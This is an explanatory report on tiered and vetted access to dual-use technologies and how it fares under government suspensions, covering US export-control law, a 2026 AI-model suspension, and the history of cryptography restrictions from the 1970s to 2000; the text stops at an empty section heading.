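# Tiered and vetted access to dual-use technologies: how such arrangements fare when governments order a suspension

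## What tiered access is, and what a suspension does to it

Tiered access is the practice of releasing different versions or amounts of a technology to different classes of user. It is common with dual-use technologies, which have legitimate civilian uses and also military or criminal ones. It is a compromise between keeping a technology secret to prevent hostile uses and publishing it to allow civilian ones. Everyone gets a weakened or guarded version, and vetted users get a fuller one. Governments, research funders and companies have tried this with encryption software, pathogen research, biological databases and advanced AI models.

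The weakness of this compromise is that a government can order the whole arrangement to stop, and vetted users may then lose access along with everyone else, whatever they did to earn it. This happened in AI on 12 June 2026, when a US export-control directive took both the public and vetted versions of an Anthropic model offline for every customer, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

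### Tiers and vetting

Congress defined "dual-use" in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 4801. Definitions*, an item is dual-use if it has civilian applications and also applications in war, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction or law enforcement. An item can be a physical good, software or "technology", which includes information needed to develop, produce or use an item. The definition is broad enough to include a lorry, so calling an item dual-use settles little about the harder question of who should get access to it and how much.

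A pharmacy is an everyday example of tiered access. Anyone can take a mild painkiller off the shelf, but the pharmacist keeps strong ones behind the counter and dispenses them only with a prescription, which means a doctor has considered the patient and the purpose. The shelf and the counter are two tiers. The counter is a vetted tier because it is open only to users whose identity, purpose or security someone has checked.

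The checks for AI models would look much the same. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 paper on preventing harm from advanced AI, suggests that developers ask for government-issued identification, as banks do under "know your customer" rules against money laundering. It also suggests asking for a written statement of intended use, modeled on the protocols that many universities require researchers to submit before dual-use work.

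Designers of tiers can sort by the technology or by the user. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) mostly sorts by the technology. Small teaching models go out to everyone with open weights (a model's weights are the learned numbers that make it up, and whoever has a copy can run it). As capability rises the user meets registration, identity checks and monitoring, and may get only a gated download or use of the model on its owner's servers. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which is about helping cyber defenders stay ahead of attackers, sorts by the user. Makers of major operating systems and security products get the full model with minimal safeguards. Smaller trusted organisations get reduced safeguards, and everyone else gets the baseline version. The privileged group qualifies because it can put the tool to good use, guards its passwords well and would cause wide damage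 if an attacker got in. (Confusingly, "Tier 1" is the most open tier in the MAIAM scheme and the most privileged one in *Asymmetry by Design*, so tier numbers mean nothing outside their own scheme.)

### What the gate controls

The reach of a suspension depends more on what users have when it is ordered than on how well they were vetted. They may have a copy of the technology, access to a hosted service, or a licence to carry out an activity.

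An owner who gives someone a copy of a program, a dataset or a file of model weights loses control over it. Shevlane (2022) gives two reasons for this in *Structured Access*. The owner cannot later take the information back, and the receiver can easily pass it on. He also describes a more basic difficulty with publishing only the harmless part of a dual-use technology. "How to" information serves good and bad ends alike, so a user has either too little to do anything with it or enough to do everything. His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that researchers at Microsoft worried was often offensive. They published the model without the final piece of code, which produces text. Users could then either get nothing out of it or find substitute code online and have the whole chatbot.

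A hosted service keeps the technology on its owner's machines. Users send requests and receive answers, but they don't get a copy of the technology. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. The owner can monitor how people use the service, block those who break the rules, limit the number of requests, change the rules later and withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous.

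A licensed activity is work that someone may do only with permission, such as experiments on a dangerous virus. An agency or a funder approves named people for named work, usually on named premises. Information about the work may be widely available, but the work also needs a laboratory, samples, staff and money, and an official can cut off access to any of these.

Hosted services and licensed activities can therefore be stopped after release, because users still depend on someone the government can find and give orders to, whereas a person with a copy can keep using it without anyone's cooperation. Even so, a suspension affects only future use. People keep the results they have already drawn from a hosted database after it closes, and the staff of a closed laboratory keep what they know.

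Some methods aim to let a supplier cut off access to a copy, as it could with a service. A software key can expire, and a developer can encrypt a model's weights so that they work well only with a secret key. Shevlane calls control over software on a user's own computer "an uphill struggle" and considers these methods less secure than hosting. Suppliers can also use contracts. Controlled-access data is research data that goes only to approved applicants under a signed use agreement, and its owner can demand that they delete their copies. Honest laboratories will comply, but the owner has no good way of knowing whether the others have.

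An order against copies mostly stops law-abiding holders, who were probably not the worry. Suspending a hosted service stops everyone at once. This works very well against hostile users, but it also cuts off vetted users, who have no copy of their own to fall back on.

### What counts as a suspension

In this report, a suspension is a temporary halt that an authority imposes on access people already had. Under a permanent ban, nobody expects the access to return. The two can be hard to tell apart while a halt is in force, because an order without an end date could last three weeks or forever.

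A suspension also differs from revocation for misconduct because good behaviour does not protect a vetted user from it. A pharmacist stops serving a patient who forges prescriptions, but if the regulator pulls the drug, patients with valid prescriptions go without it too. In the US, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses dual-use exports, can deny export privileges to a person convicted of certain offences and can issue a temporary denial order to prevent an imminent violation. It can also suspend licences, even when no one has done anything wrong. The eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, lists these powers separately in *§ 764.6 Protective administrative measures*. BIS's *Export Administration Regulations*, a Federal Register notice, explains that the bureau may suspend a licence to prevent transactions in which the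 United States later acquires an interest, "including a foreign policy interest".

In a voluntary moratorium, the people doing the work decide for themselves when to stop and when to start again. The distinction from a suspension is not always clear, because a government can ask before it orders. BIS (2024), in guidance to exporters, describes "Project Guardian" requests, in which it asks a company to watch for a particular customer or product inquiry, and to refuse the order or at least hold it. Compliance is voluntary only in a limited sense, because a company that volunteers information in response earns leniency in any later enforcement case, even an unrelated one, while one that knowingly goes ahead despite an unresolved warning sign can expect harsher treatment.

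Ordinary adjustments by the owner are not suspensions either. *Asymmetry by Design*, for example, describes access levels that would change constantly, with more defenders gaining access as software makers fix old flaws.

A blanket suspension ends access for every tier, including vetted users. A selective suspension ends it only for some users, uses or versions, often through a carve-out, which is an exemption for named users, uses or projects. It makes more sense to classify a suspension by who actually lost access than by the wording of the order, which is a poor guide to the result. The June 2026 directive covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic disabled the models for all customers, saying it had to do so to ensure compliance.

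### US export control in plain steps

Several of the orders in this history relied on export controls, which sort people differently than a vetted tier does. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) names several statutes under which the United States restricts exports. The main one for dual-use items is now the 2018 Act, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carries out through the Export Administration Regulations.

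An exporter starts with the Commerce Control List. BIS divides it into ten categories, each with five product groups, and gives every entry a code. In 3A001, for example, the 3 is the category and the A is the group, which covers finished items, equipment and components. Companies may classify their own products, although BIS warns that this takes a technical understanding of the item. The exporter then looks up the destination on a country chart. If the chart has a "yes" under the reason the United States controls the item, the export needs a licence, which is an individual permission from BIS. Otherwise it usually doesn't, although the customer or the purpose can still make a licence necessary. For example, exporters need one for any item subject to the regulations, even if it isn't on the list, if they know it is going to certain foreign military-intelligence bodies.

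Before applying for a licence, an exporter checks for a licence exception, which BIS's *Part 740* defines as a standing authorisation to make a defined class of exports, on stated conditions, without an individual licence. If the exception does not overcome every licence requirement that applies, BIS expects an application. Licence exceptions are the nearest thing in export law to a general carve-out, but they are weak. The eCFR's *§ 740.2 Restrictions on all License Exceptions* allows BIS to suspend any of them "in whole or in part, without notice", so a selective suspension is legally available. BIS can even order the return of a shipment that is already under way, though this does not work for a file that has already arrived. The section's restrictions repeatedly leave one exception, GOV, available. Among other things, GOV covers official use by US government staff and agencies, which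 makes the government the best-protected privileged user in this system.

The validated end-user programme is a more obviously vetted tier, in which approved applicants can receive certain dual-use items without a BIS licence. Miller & Chevalier (2026), a law firm, reports that BIS removed three Chinese facilities from the programme with effect from the end of 2025. BIS can therefore withdraw approval from particular members without closing the tier.

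BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines "export" to include releasing technology or source code (the program text that people write) to a foreign person inside the United States, which lawyers call a deemed export. The rule excludes object code, the compiled form that a machine runs. A deemed export is treated as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. If a Brazilian engineer on a work visa reads controlled source code in an office in Ohio, her employer has exported it to Brazil. The rule does not apply to US citizens, permanent residents or certain protected people, such as refugees. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports* page, fundamental research whose results scientists ordinarily publish is also exempt.

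The deemed-export rule is a bad fit for a vetted tier because it sorts people by citizenship and residence rather than by trust. A foreign security researcher who has passed every check still counts as a foreign person under the rule, while an unvetted American does not.

Finally, BIS can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on that company at once and without public rulemaking. The regulations contain standard clauses for this. The one on military intelligence, for instance, allows BIS to inform an exporter "individually by specific notice" or through the Federal Register. In the letter, BIS states which items or activities are covered, how to apply for a licence and what policy it will follow in judging applications. According to BIS, the letter binds only the recipient, but ignoring it carries the same administrative and criminal penalties as breaking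 any other licence requirement.

Strictly speaking, BIS could still license any export that such a letter covers. But the exporter has to stop on the day the letter arrives and can't resume until BIS grants a licence. If BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial, as it does for military-intelligence users, it may never grant one. For a hosted service with customers already connected, a licence requirement that takes effect immediately has the same practical effect as a suspension.

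These letters are private, so their use is hard to measure. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, published by the legal commentary site Just Security (2026), describes them as a fairly regular tool against sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, usually aimed at specific buyers and often followed by a broader public rule. Export Compliance Daily (2023), a trade publication, quoted a lawyer who was seeing more and more of them and complained that they covered items not on the control list and did not treat companies equally. Both complaints seem fair, and both follow from the design, since a letter meant to restrict a single firm quickly will bypass the list and leave out that firm's competitors. The letters also seem to conflict with the policy Congress wrote into the 2018 Act, which appears in the U.S. Code and commits the government to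 using export controls only after full consideration of the economic impact, and only to the extent necessary.

### Four questions for every case

Encryption software, virus research and AI models have little in common technically, so comparing them takes a fixed set of questions:

1. Did vetted users keep their access during the suspension?
2. If they lost it, for how long?
3. Did excluded users stay excluded?
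4. Did access return on changed terms?

Together, the answers show how durable an arrangement is, meaning how far vetted users keep or soon regain access under a suspension while excluded users stay excluded. Researchers who already hold copies of a program will normally keep their access through any order, but if the same program is on public servers abroad, excluded users can get it too. A hosted service that shuts down for everyone keeps excluded users out, but vetted users lose access too.

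An interruption can last long after a government lifts its order. A laboratory, for example, may have lost its staff in the meantime. The harm depends on the user as well as the length of the interruption. A security team that needs a tool to repair a flaw this week is worse off after ten days without it than a historian of science would be after a year.

Changed terms are the easiest of these to overlook. Access returns under a different arrangement, which may involve a shorter list of approved organisations, new identity checks or a weaker version of the technology. A government that used to have no say may now approve each user by name.

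## Cryptography research under secrecy orders and voluntary review, 1975 to 1991

Until the 1970s the US government had a near-monopoly on serious cryptography, the study of codes and ciphers. The National Security Agency (NSA), which deciphers foreign governments' communications and protects American ones, did the work in secret. Then banks and computer companies began to need ciphers too, and in January 1977 the government issued one designed by IBM, the Data Encryption Standard. According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), IBM kept the design principles secret at the NSA's request, and the agency had persuaded the company that a shorter key was long enough. A Senate committee found that the NSA had not tampered with the design. The standard was in effect a public tier, while the fuller knowledge stayed with a few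 people at the NSA and IBM, a division that university researchers were already undoing.

### Why public-key cryptography alarmed the NSA

Older ciphers use the same secret key to lock and unlock a message, so the two parties have to share it beforehand, for example by courier. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way to agree on a key without sending it. Suppose two people agree in public on a prime number, 23, and a base, 5. One of them picks a secret number, 3, raises 5 to that power, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, which is 10. The other does the same with 7 and sends 17. The first person then raises 17 to the power 3, and the second raises 10 to the power 7. After dividing by 23, both have a remainder of 14, which they can use as the key. An eavesdropper has seen 23, 5, 10 and 17 and has to work out one of the secret powers. This is easy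 with small numbers, but nobody has published a practical way to do it on an ordinary computer when the prime is hundreds of digits long.

Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) soon followed with a full public-key cipher. The House committee's report compares such a cipher to a mailbox with two combinations. The owner gives everyone the combination for putting messages in and keeps the one for taking them out.

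The NSA regarded the Diffie–Hellman technique as classified, although it accepted that Diffie and Hellman had worked without access to secrets. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes the government's worries that foreign governments might adopt ciphers the NSA could not break, or learn from published attacks that their existing ciphers were weak. Published research might also endanger American codes, because cipher machines stay in service for decades. Some in use in 1982 dated from shortly after the Second World War, and the NSA was designing others to last until 2030.

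Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, told Congress in 1980 that academics had not yet produced anything the government hadn't already examined. His staff were more afraid of what the same people might discover in the next ten years. This account is hard to check because the evidence was secret, but it would explain why the agency worried about research that did not threaten any particular code.

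The NSA could do little to stop researchers from publishing work on cryptography. Its director, Bobby Inman, said in a 1979 speech that he knew of no limits on publishing such work inside the United States. The government did control exports, patents and research grants, and the disputes of the next few years were over these controls.

### The 1977 letter

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, a member of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society, wrote to warn it that papers planned for a symposium could expose the authors and the society to prosecution under arms-export law. Meyer gave only his home address, but he turned out to work for the NSA. The talks at issue included work by Hellman's group at Stanford, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996).

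The threat had some legal basis. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations listed cryptographic devices, and unpublished technical data about them, alongside munitions. Sharing such data with a foreigner counted as an export, even at a conference in the United States. Published data was exempt, but the act of publishing could itself be read as a violation.

The IEEE went ahead with the presentations despite Meyer's letter, but the letter led some professors to present their graduate students' papers themselves, so that a university's lawyers would defend the speaker. The government took no action, and the Senate Intelligence Committee later concluded that Meyer had written on his own initiative.

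In May 1978 the Justice Department advised the White House that the regulations were unconstitutional insofar as they imposed prior restraint on privately developed cryptographic ideas. The department thought a narrower review before publication might be lawful if it came with clear guidelines and procedural safeguards. The NSA's lawyers disagreed, and the public did not see the opinion until a House subcommittee released it in 1980. Courts did not take up the related question of whether computer code is speech until the 1990s.

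### The secrecy orders of 1978

Patent law gave the government a stronger legal basis. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office shows applications in sensitive fields to the defence agencies. If an agency head believes disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security", the office must order the inventor to keep the invention secret and withhold the patent. An order lasts a year, and the agency can have it renewed. An inventor who wilfully discloses the invention risks a $10,000 fine and two years in prison.

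An inventor under a secrecy order can ask for a permit to tell named people, appeal to the Secretary of Commerce or claim compensation. The House Committee on Government Operations had a low opinion of these remedies. Inventors had made only 29 compensation claims to the Defense Department since 1945, roughly one for every thousand orders, and no court had ever reviewed whether an order was justified.

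Most secrecy orders went to people who already worked with classified information. Of the 243 orders that the Patent Office issued in fiscal 1979, 200 covered applications already marked as classified when they arrived. The other 43 went to applicants who had given no sign of expecting one. George Davida had received an order in the same circumstances in 1978.

Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had invented a cipher device with help from a federal research grant, and a university foundation had applied for a patent on it. The secrecy order, dated 21 April 1978, allowed him to discuss the invention only with agents of the US government. In the terms of the previous section, this was close to a blanket suspension with a carve-out for officials. The order gave no reason, end date or method of appeal.

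The order also came too late, because Davida had already put some of the material in a grant proposal and his department might have sent his technical report to anyone who asked for it. He was supposed to give the government the names of people who had received the report, and he worried that he might have to prove he had not leaked it. He first heard of the order by telephone, with several students in the room.

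The university's chancellor protested, newspapers took up the story, and on 15 June the Patent Office withdrew the order after eight weeks. Inman called the order a bureaucratic error by middle managers, since the material was already in the open literature. He also said no order would have been considered if Davida had published in a journal instead of seeking a patent. Inman meant this as a defence, but he was also conceding that the law could reach only people who applied for patents.

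Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle received a secrecy order at about the same time for the Phasorphone, a cheap voice scrambler for citizens' band and marine radio. Several companies had shown interest in it before the partners applied for a patent, according to Reason's *Data Privacy*. Inman approved this order personally. He told the journal *Science* that his reviewers had disagreed and that, when there was doubt, he preferred to err on the side of national security. Neither the NSA's research directorate nor its communications-security directorate had wanted the device classified, according to an internal NSA history that a reader quotes in the comments under Schneier's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021). This makes his decision look more stubborn than cautious.

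Nicolai publicly accused the NSA of trying to limit Americans' privacy, and the Patent Office lifted the secrecy order on 11 October 1978, nearly six months after imposing it. The partners received their patent in February 1980. Inman complained to Congress that their publicists were using the order in advertising to suggest that anything the NSA wanted to restrict must be worth buying.

Publicity was the main reason both inventors got their rights back without new conditions, a better result than the law guaranteed. An earlier inventor, David Pelton Moore, spent about a year under an order in 1956 and 1957 and testified that it ended the United Mine Workers' interest in financing his explosive. After the Davida affair, the NSA began requiring a board of senior employees to agree before it asked for an order. By 1980 the agency had only seven orders in force, six of them on inventions from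 the 1930s.

### Voluntary review

Inman wanted a broader power than patent law gave him, similar to the government's control over atomic research. He asked universities for a dialogue. The American Council on Education, an association of colleges, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group with money from the National Science Foundation (NSF). The group first met in March 1980, and its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators, the NSA's general counsel and Davida.

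None of the academics asked for security clearance, so they could not judge how dangerous open research was and agreed to treat the danger as a working assumption. In May 1980 they voted 7 to 1 to consider a system of restraint on publication, without deciding whether they wanted one. By September, nobody had yet given them the Justice Department's opinion on prior restraint.

The group rejected a compulsory system and in 1981 recommended a trial of a voluntary one. As Wallerstein describes it, the NSA would invite authors to send it their cryptography manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. It could ask for changes, deletions or a delay, and would explain its reasons "to the extent feasible". An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Nobody had to send the NSA a paper, and authors and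 journals could ignore the result.

Davida wrote the only dissent. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applies directly to real systems. He had told Congress that microprocessors could turn a theoretical procedure into an encrypting machine almost overnight. He also feared that a voluntary system would be a step towards a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as proof that controls were needed.

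Researchers had submitted about 46 papers for voluntary review by 1982, a fair share of the output of a field that published fewer than 100 a year. The NSA objected to two of them and settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction. Conditions for review were unusually good because the field had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom knew each other, and the NSA understood the subject as well as they did.

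Refusing to cooperate was difficult in practice because the government also controlled grants. In August 1980 the NSF told Adleman that it would not fund parts of his proposal, and Inman then called to offer NSA funding. After Adleman refused the agency's money, the NSF approved his grant in December, but required him to hold back any potentially classifiable results for up to sixty days while officials reviewed them. MIT, where Rivest worked, objected to the same wording and had enough bargaining power to negotiate a milder version for him.

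The NSA was not content with voluntary review. Diffie and Landau (2002) write that it had hoped the study group would recommend legal restraints, and they call its bid for control a dramatic failure, though Diffie was not a neutral observer. The agency worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip past its reviewers, and it expected the risk to grow as more people entered the field. It also disliked reviewing manuscripts at the same time as the journals, with good reason, because other people already had copies by the time it could object.

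### Merkle's paper and PGP

Ralph Merkle, who had helped invent public-key cryptography as a student, designed two ciphers at Xerox in 1989. The ciphers, Khufu and Khafre, were meant to run fast in ordinary software. Xerox sent his paper on them to the NSA, which asked the company not to publish it. Xerox, a large government contractor, agreed. But a reviewer passed a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer and civil-liberties activist, who posted it on an internet discussion group that July. The government did not prosecute Gilmore, and Merkle presented the ciphers at a conference the following year.

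Dozens of cryptography papers still went through voluntary review after Davida publicly declined to take part, so one refusal does not necessarily make such a scheme fail. In Merkle's case, his employer did what the NSA asked, but the restriction failed because someone else had a copy of the paper. A refusal matters when the person refusing holds the material the scheme is meant to restrict. A single leak is enough to release that material, however many other people cooperate, and the leaker need never have joined the scheme.

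Philip Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, had not joined the voluntary review system. He wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that put public-key cryptography on home computers. He released it in June 1991, when a bill before the Senate called on makers of communications equipment to ensure that the government could obtain the plain text of messages. Other people posted the program online, and copies soon reached other countries. Volunteers in Europe and New Zealand did much of the work on the next major version. They released it from outside the United States in 1992 so that Americans could import it without an export licence.

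In 1993 federal investigators began looking into whether Zimmermann had broken the arms-export rules. For about three years he faced possible imprisonment, until prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without charging him. The investigation put pressure on Zimmermann, but it could not stop anyone from using the program, because every user, in the United States or abroad, already had a copy.

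## Graded export of encryption, 1992 to 2000

Zimmermann gave PGP away, so the government could not threaten his sales, but it could threaten those of software companies. American information-technology firms made about half of their sales to foreign customers, and they needed government permission to sell encryption abroad. In the 1990s officials used this control to sort encryption products into tiers by strength, buyer and purpose. The tiers were a standing restriction rather than a suspension, but they are the best record of a government deliberately keeping the publicly available version of a technology weak for years.

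### The 40-bit limit

Until July 1992, according to Reason's *Code Words* (1992), the NSA used arms-export rules to keep practically all American products with cryptography out of foreign markets. On 17 July, the Bush administration and the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, agreed on a fast track for mass-market software. Programs qualified if they used RC2 or RC4, two ciphers owned by the company RSA Data Security, with 40-bit keys. A key's length determines how many possible keys an eavesdropper may have to try. Garfinkel's *NSA allows encryption* quotes a critic who thought 40 bits so weak that the deal would "promulgate a false sense of security".

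According to the National Academies, a product qualified only if users could not change the encryption or lengthen the keys. If it used public-key cryptography to exchange the 40-bit key, the numbers involved could be at most 512 bits long. (Public-key numbers have to be much longer than ordinary keys to give the same protection.) The State Department then sent the company test data and a key. If the product encrypted the data correctly, it moved from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list, where the government reviewed it once instead of approving each export. The State Department published these terms in a newsletter, so it could change them without asking for public comment. The Academies' committee could find no analytical basis for choosing 40 bits and thought the number was probably a political compromise.

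Inside the United States anyone could sell or use encryption of any strength, but many Americans ended up with the export version. Netscape sold a boxed browser that supported 128-bit keys, but its downloadable version had weak encryption because foreigners could download it too. Because downloading was easier, the weak version had far more American users. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit encryption module. Domestic customers could replace it, but the committee expected that many would not. Writing two versions of a program cost little, but marketing and supporting both was expensive.

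Banks had the best terms. Products built only for banking or money transactions could be exported with keys of any length, because officials accepted that the world's financial system needed strong protection. Banks were also the main customers for encryption when the government made this exemption. The State Department usually licensed strong encryption for the foreign offices of American-controlled companies, too, but this practice was unwritten, and sellers often could not tell beforehand whether a buyer would qualify. Eligibility depended on ownership, which had little to do with the need for protection. One multinational had customer-support offices in China at a site owned by a Chinese company, and the export rules hindered it from encrypting files there. Intruders broke in and apparently copied its papers and computer files.

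### What the key lengths meant

Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), the government's 1977 cipher, uses 56-bit keys, which have 2^56 possible values, or about 72 quadrillion. This is 65,536 times as many as 40-bit keys have. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, or about 3.4 × 10^38.

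In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez of INRIA, a French research institute, answered a challenge to decrypt an order sent through Netscape's online shop. Netscape had protected the order with the export form of SSL (Secure Sockets Layer), the system browsers used for private connections. According to the National Academies, Doligez used about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers to try one key after another. He found the right one in eight days, after trying a little more than half of the possible keys. The following January an MIT undergraduate did the same in eight days on a single $83,000 graphics computer, which tried more than 830,000 keys a second.

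At that speed, a general-purpose computer would take about 2,750 years to try every 56-bit key, but specialized hardware is much faster. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, demonstrated a machine built only to search for DES keys. It cost less than $250,000. Its roughly 1,800 custom chips together tested about 90 billion keys a second and found the key to a challenge message in 56 hours, after trying about a quarter of the possibilities.

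The table gives the time each machine would need to try every key, assuming it could run at the same speed on any cipher. On average, a machine would find the right key halfway through.

| Key length | Possible keys | MIT student's computer, 1996 | DES search machine, 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 15 days | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 2,750 years | 9 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 10^25 years | 10^20 years |

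By 1998, a small charity could afford a machine that could break a 56-bit key, while a million such machines would have needed about a hundred trillion years to break a 128-bit key. Presumably the NSA wanted exported encryption to be something it could break and most other people could not. But its only advantage over them was that it could afford more computing, and computing got cheaper every year while the limit stayed the same.

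### Clipper and key recovery

Officials also looked for a way to allow strong encryption and still be able to read the messages. In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls using 80-bit keys and a secret cipher from the NSA. Users could have strong encryption if the government kept a spare key, an arrangement called key escrow.

Each chip had a serial number and a permanent key, and two federal agencies were each to hold half of that key. At the start of a call, the chip sent a 128-bit block called the law enforcement access field, which contained the serial number, the key for that call encrypted with the chip's permanent key, and a 16-bit checksum. Police with a warrant could read the serial number with a key common to all the chips, then collect the two halves of the permanent key from the agencies and recover the key for the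 call. To stop people from leaving the block out, the receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it received a block with a valid checksum.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, reported in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* that the checksum was too short. It had only 16 bits, so about one random block in 65,536 would pass the test. Blaze had a computer send random blocks to a prototype until it accepted one, which took about forty minutes on average. A user could then encrypt with the NSA's own cipher while the police recovered nonsense in place of the key. Few people would wait forty minutes before a telephone call, but the delay would hardly matter for e-mail or stored files. The method did not break the cipher, but for the government's purposes it was worse than a break because it gave users the strong tier without requiring them to accept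 its condition.

Clipper was voluntary, and almost nobody outside the government bought it. The administration then tried a version in which private companies could hold the spare keys, and it used export permission as the incentive. In November 1996 President Clinton moved non-military encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department. *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), issued by the Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS) at the end of December, set out the new terms. For two years companies could export 56-bit products if they committed to building or marketing products with key recovery, meaning that officials with legal authority could get the plain text "without the cooperation or knowledge of the user". A company had to renew its permission every six months by showing that it had met the milestones in its plan.

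The vetting was odd because the bureau examined suppliers for their support of its policy, and a supplier could qualify without any check on its customers beyond the usual embargoes. The bureau did, however, plan for what would happen to users when the permission ran out. Companies could keep supporting 56-bit products after the two years ended, and under a licence they could sell existing customers more copies in proportion to what they already had.

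Forty-five commenters responded to the rule, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items* (September 1998). Many found the key-recovery criteria too bureaucratic and legalistic, and several objected to the six-month reviews. Exporters also found the Commerce Department slower and stricter than the State Department. To add one country to a licence that already covered thirty, exporters had only needed to send the State Department a letter, but Commerce required a new application.

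The September rule allowed banks in listed countries to receive general-purpose encryption of any key length from suppliers with no key-recovery plan. In December, another rule with the same title, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items* (1998), ended the requirements for key-recovery plans and six-month reviews. It released 56-bit products to every destination except Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria. It also extended the strong tier, within narrow limits, to insurers, health and medical users, online merchants and the foreign subsidiaries of American companies. A merchant could use strong encryption to take orders and payments but not to offer general messaging, and foreign drug manufacturers did not count as health users.

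The administration had announced these changes in mid-September, two months after the Electronic Frontier Foundation's demonstration. Whether or not the demonstration influenced the decision, allowing the export of 56-bit encryption was no longer much of a concession.

### Server Gated Cryptography

Permission to use strong encryption did not help a bank much if its customers abroad had 40-bit browsers. To solve this, Netscape and Microsoft shipped export browsers with the code for strong encryption included but disabled, according to *Server Gated Cryptography*, a University of Cambridge teaching note named after the method.

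A certificate is a digital document that vouches for a website's identity. A bank first obtained a special kind of certificate from one of a few approved certification authorities. When a customer connected, the browser and the bank's server set up a normal export-strength connection, and the server presented its certificate. If the browser recognised the certificate as special, it began a second handshake, and the two sides switched to 128-bit keys. If not, they used the strongest encryption that both could normally offer. NetIQ's *Using Step-Up Cryptography* describes the second handshake as travelling inside the connection that the first had protected.

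Microsoft obtained an export licence for its version from the Commerce Department and announced that more than 20 banks would use it, among them Wells Fargo in the United States, Inverlat in Mexico and Bankers Trust in Australia (Microsoft, 1997). There was no key escrow. The bank was the vetted user, and its customers were not checked. A customer in Ecuador with a standard export browser could have the same protection as one in New York while she looked at her account, but her browser returned to 40-bit encryption when she visited an ordinary website.

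The arrangement gave vetted institutions what they needed with little inconvenience to their customers, and it was much better designed than the key-recovery plans. Its weakness was that the disabled code was on computers all over the world. Alex de Joode explained to a bank customer on the Cypherpunks mailing list that all browsers contained 128-bit encryption, which was how Fortify worked. Fortify was a free program that altered an export copy of Netscape to use strong encryption with any website that supported it. De Joode's own group offered 128-bit versions of the popular browsers. Attempts to control software on users' own computers, which Shevlane calls an "uphill struggle", were already failing in the 1990s.

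The special certificates stayed on sale after the restrictions that had made them useful ended. After 2000 some certificate authorities still charged much more for them than for ordinary certificates, although the two kinds differed by only a few bits of data. The special certificates made a difference only to old browsers, which, according to the Cambridge note, people should not have been using for anything sensitive.

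### The government's case

Officials did not expect to keep strong encryption from foreigners forever. In its 1996 report, a National Research Council committee, 13 of whose 16 members held security clearances, concluded after talking to senior officials that the controls had two purposes. They were meant to delay the spread of strong encryption and to let the government see and influence what companies were developing, since a company had to explain its product to get permission to export it.

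The case for delay was that few people would install a separate program to encrypt their messages, but millions would use encryption built into their browser or word processor, often without noticing. American companies dominated the market for such software. More than half of the world's information-technology sales came from the United States, and a January 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA found no general-purpose software with encryption from any foreign manufacturer. Holding back American products therefore delayed encryption for most ordinary users abroad, and much of the traffic that intelligence agencies collected was still unencrypted.

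Critics pointed to a survey by Trusted Information Systems, a security company, which had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996. The committee read brochures for some of the foreign products and was unimpressed. A British product accepted a single character as a key, and an Israeli one came with a "super-password" that the seller knew. But the committee had no reason to think American stand-alone products were better on average, and it noted several legal ways around the controls. An American company could sell a program without encryption to a foreign partner, which would add its own encryption. A foreign company could also buy the American company outright.

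The committee concluded that the controls had slowed the use of encryption abroad. It could not say by how much, because most Americans were not using encryption either, even though they were free to. It also pointed out that major powers relied on their own ciphers, which export rules could not affect. The controls probably did cause a delay, but mostly for people and organisations that were not going to design their own ciphers.

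For most dual-use goods, the law required officials to consider whether a buyer could get the same thing elsewhere. President Clinton exempted encryption from this requirement in November 1996. He stated in the order that exports could do harm even where comparable foreign products existed, and that the facts about those products were too sensitive for disclosure or judicial review. He may have been right, but the secrecy prevented anyone outside the government from checking his claims.

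The committee recommended relaxing the controls progressively without abolishing them. It said that products with 56-bit DES should be easy to export, and that stronger ones should go quickly to approved companies that agreed to hand over plain text in response to a lawful request. The remaining controls would "buy time" for the intelligence agencies to adjust. The committee also opposed the immediate, aggressive promotion of key escrow, Tech Monitor reported. Its advice hurt the administration more than the industry's complaints did, because it came from people who had seen the classified evidence and accepted the argument for delay, but still concluded that the country would be better off with more encryption.

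### Karn, Bernstein and Junger

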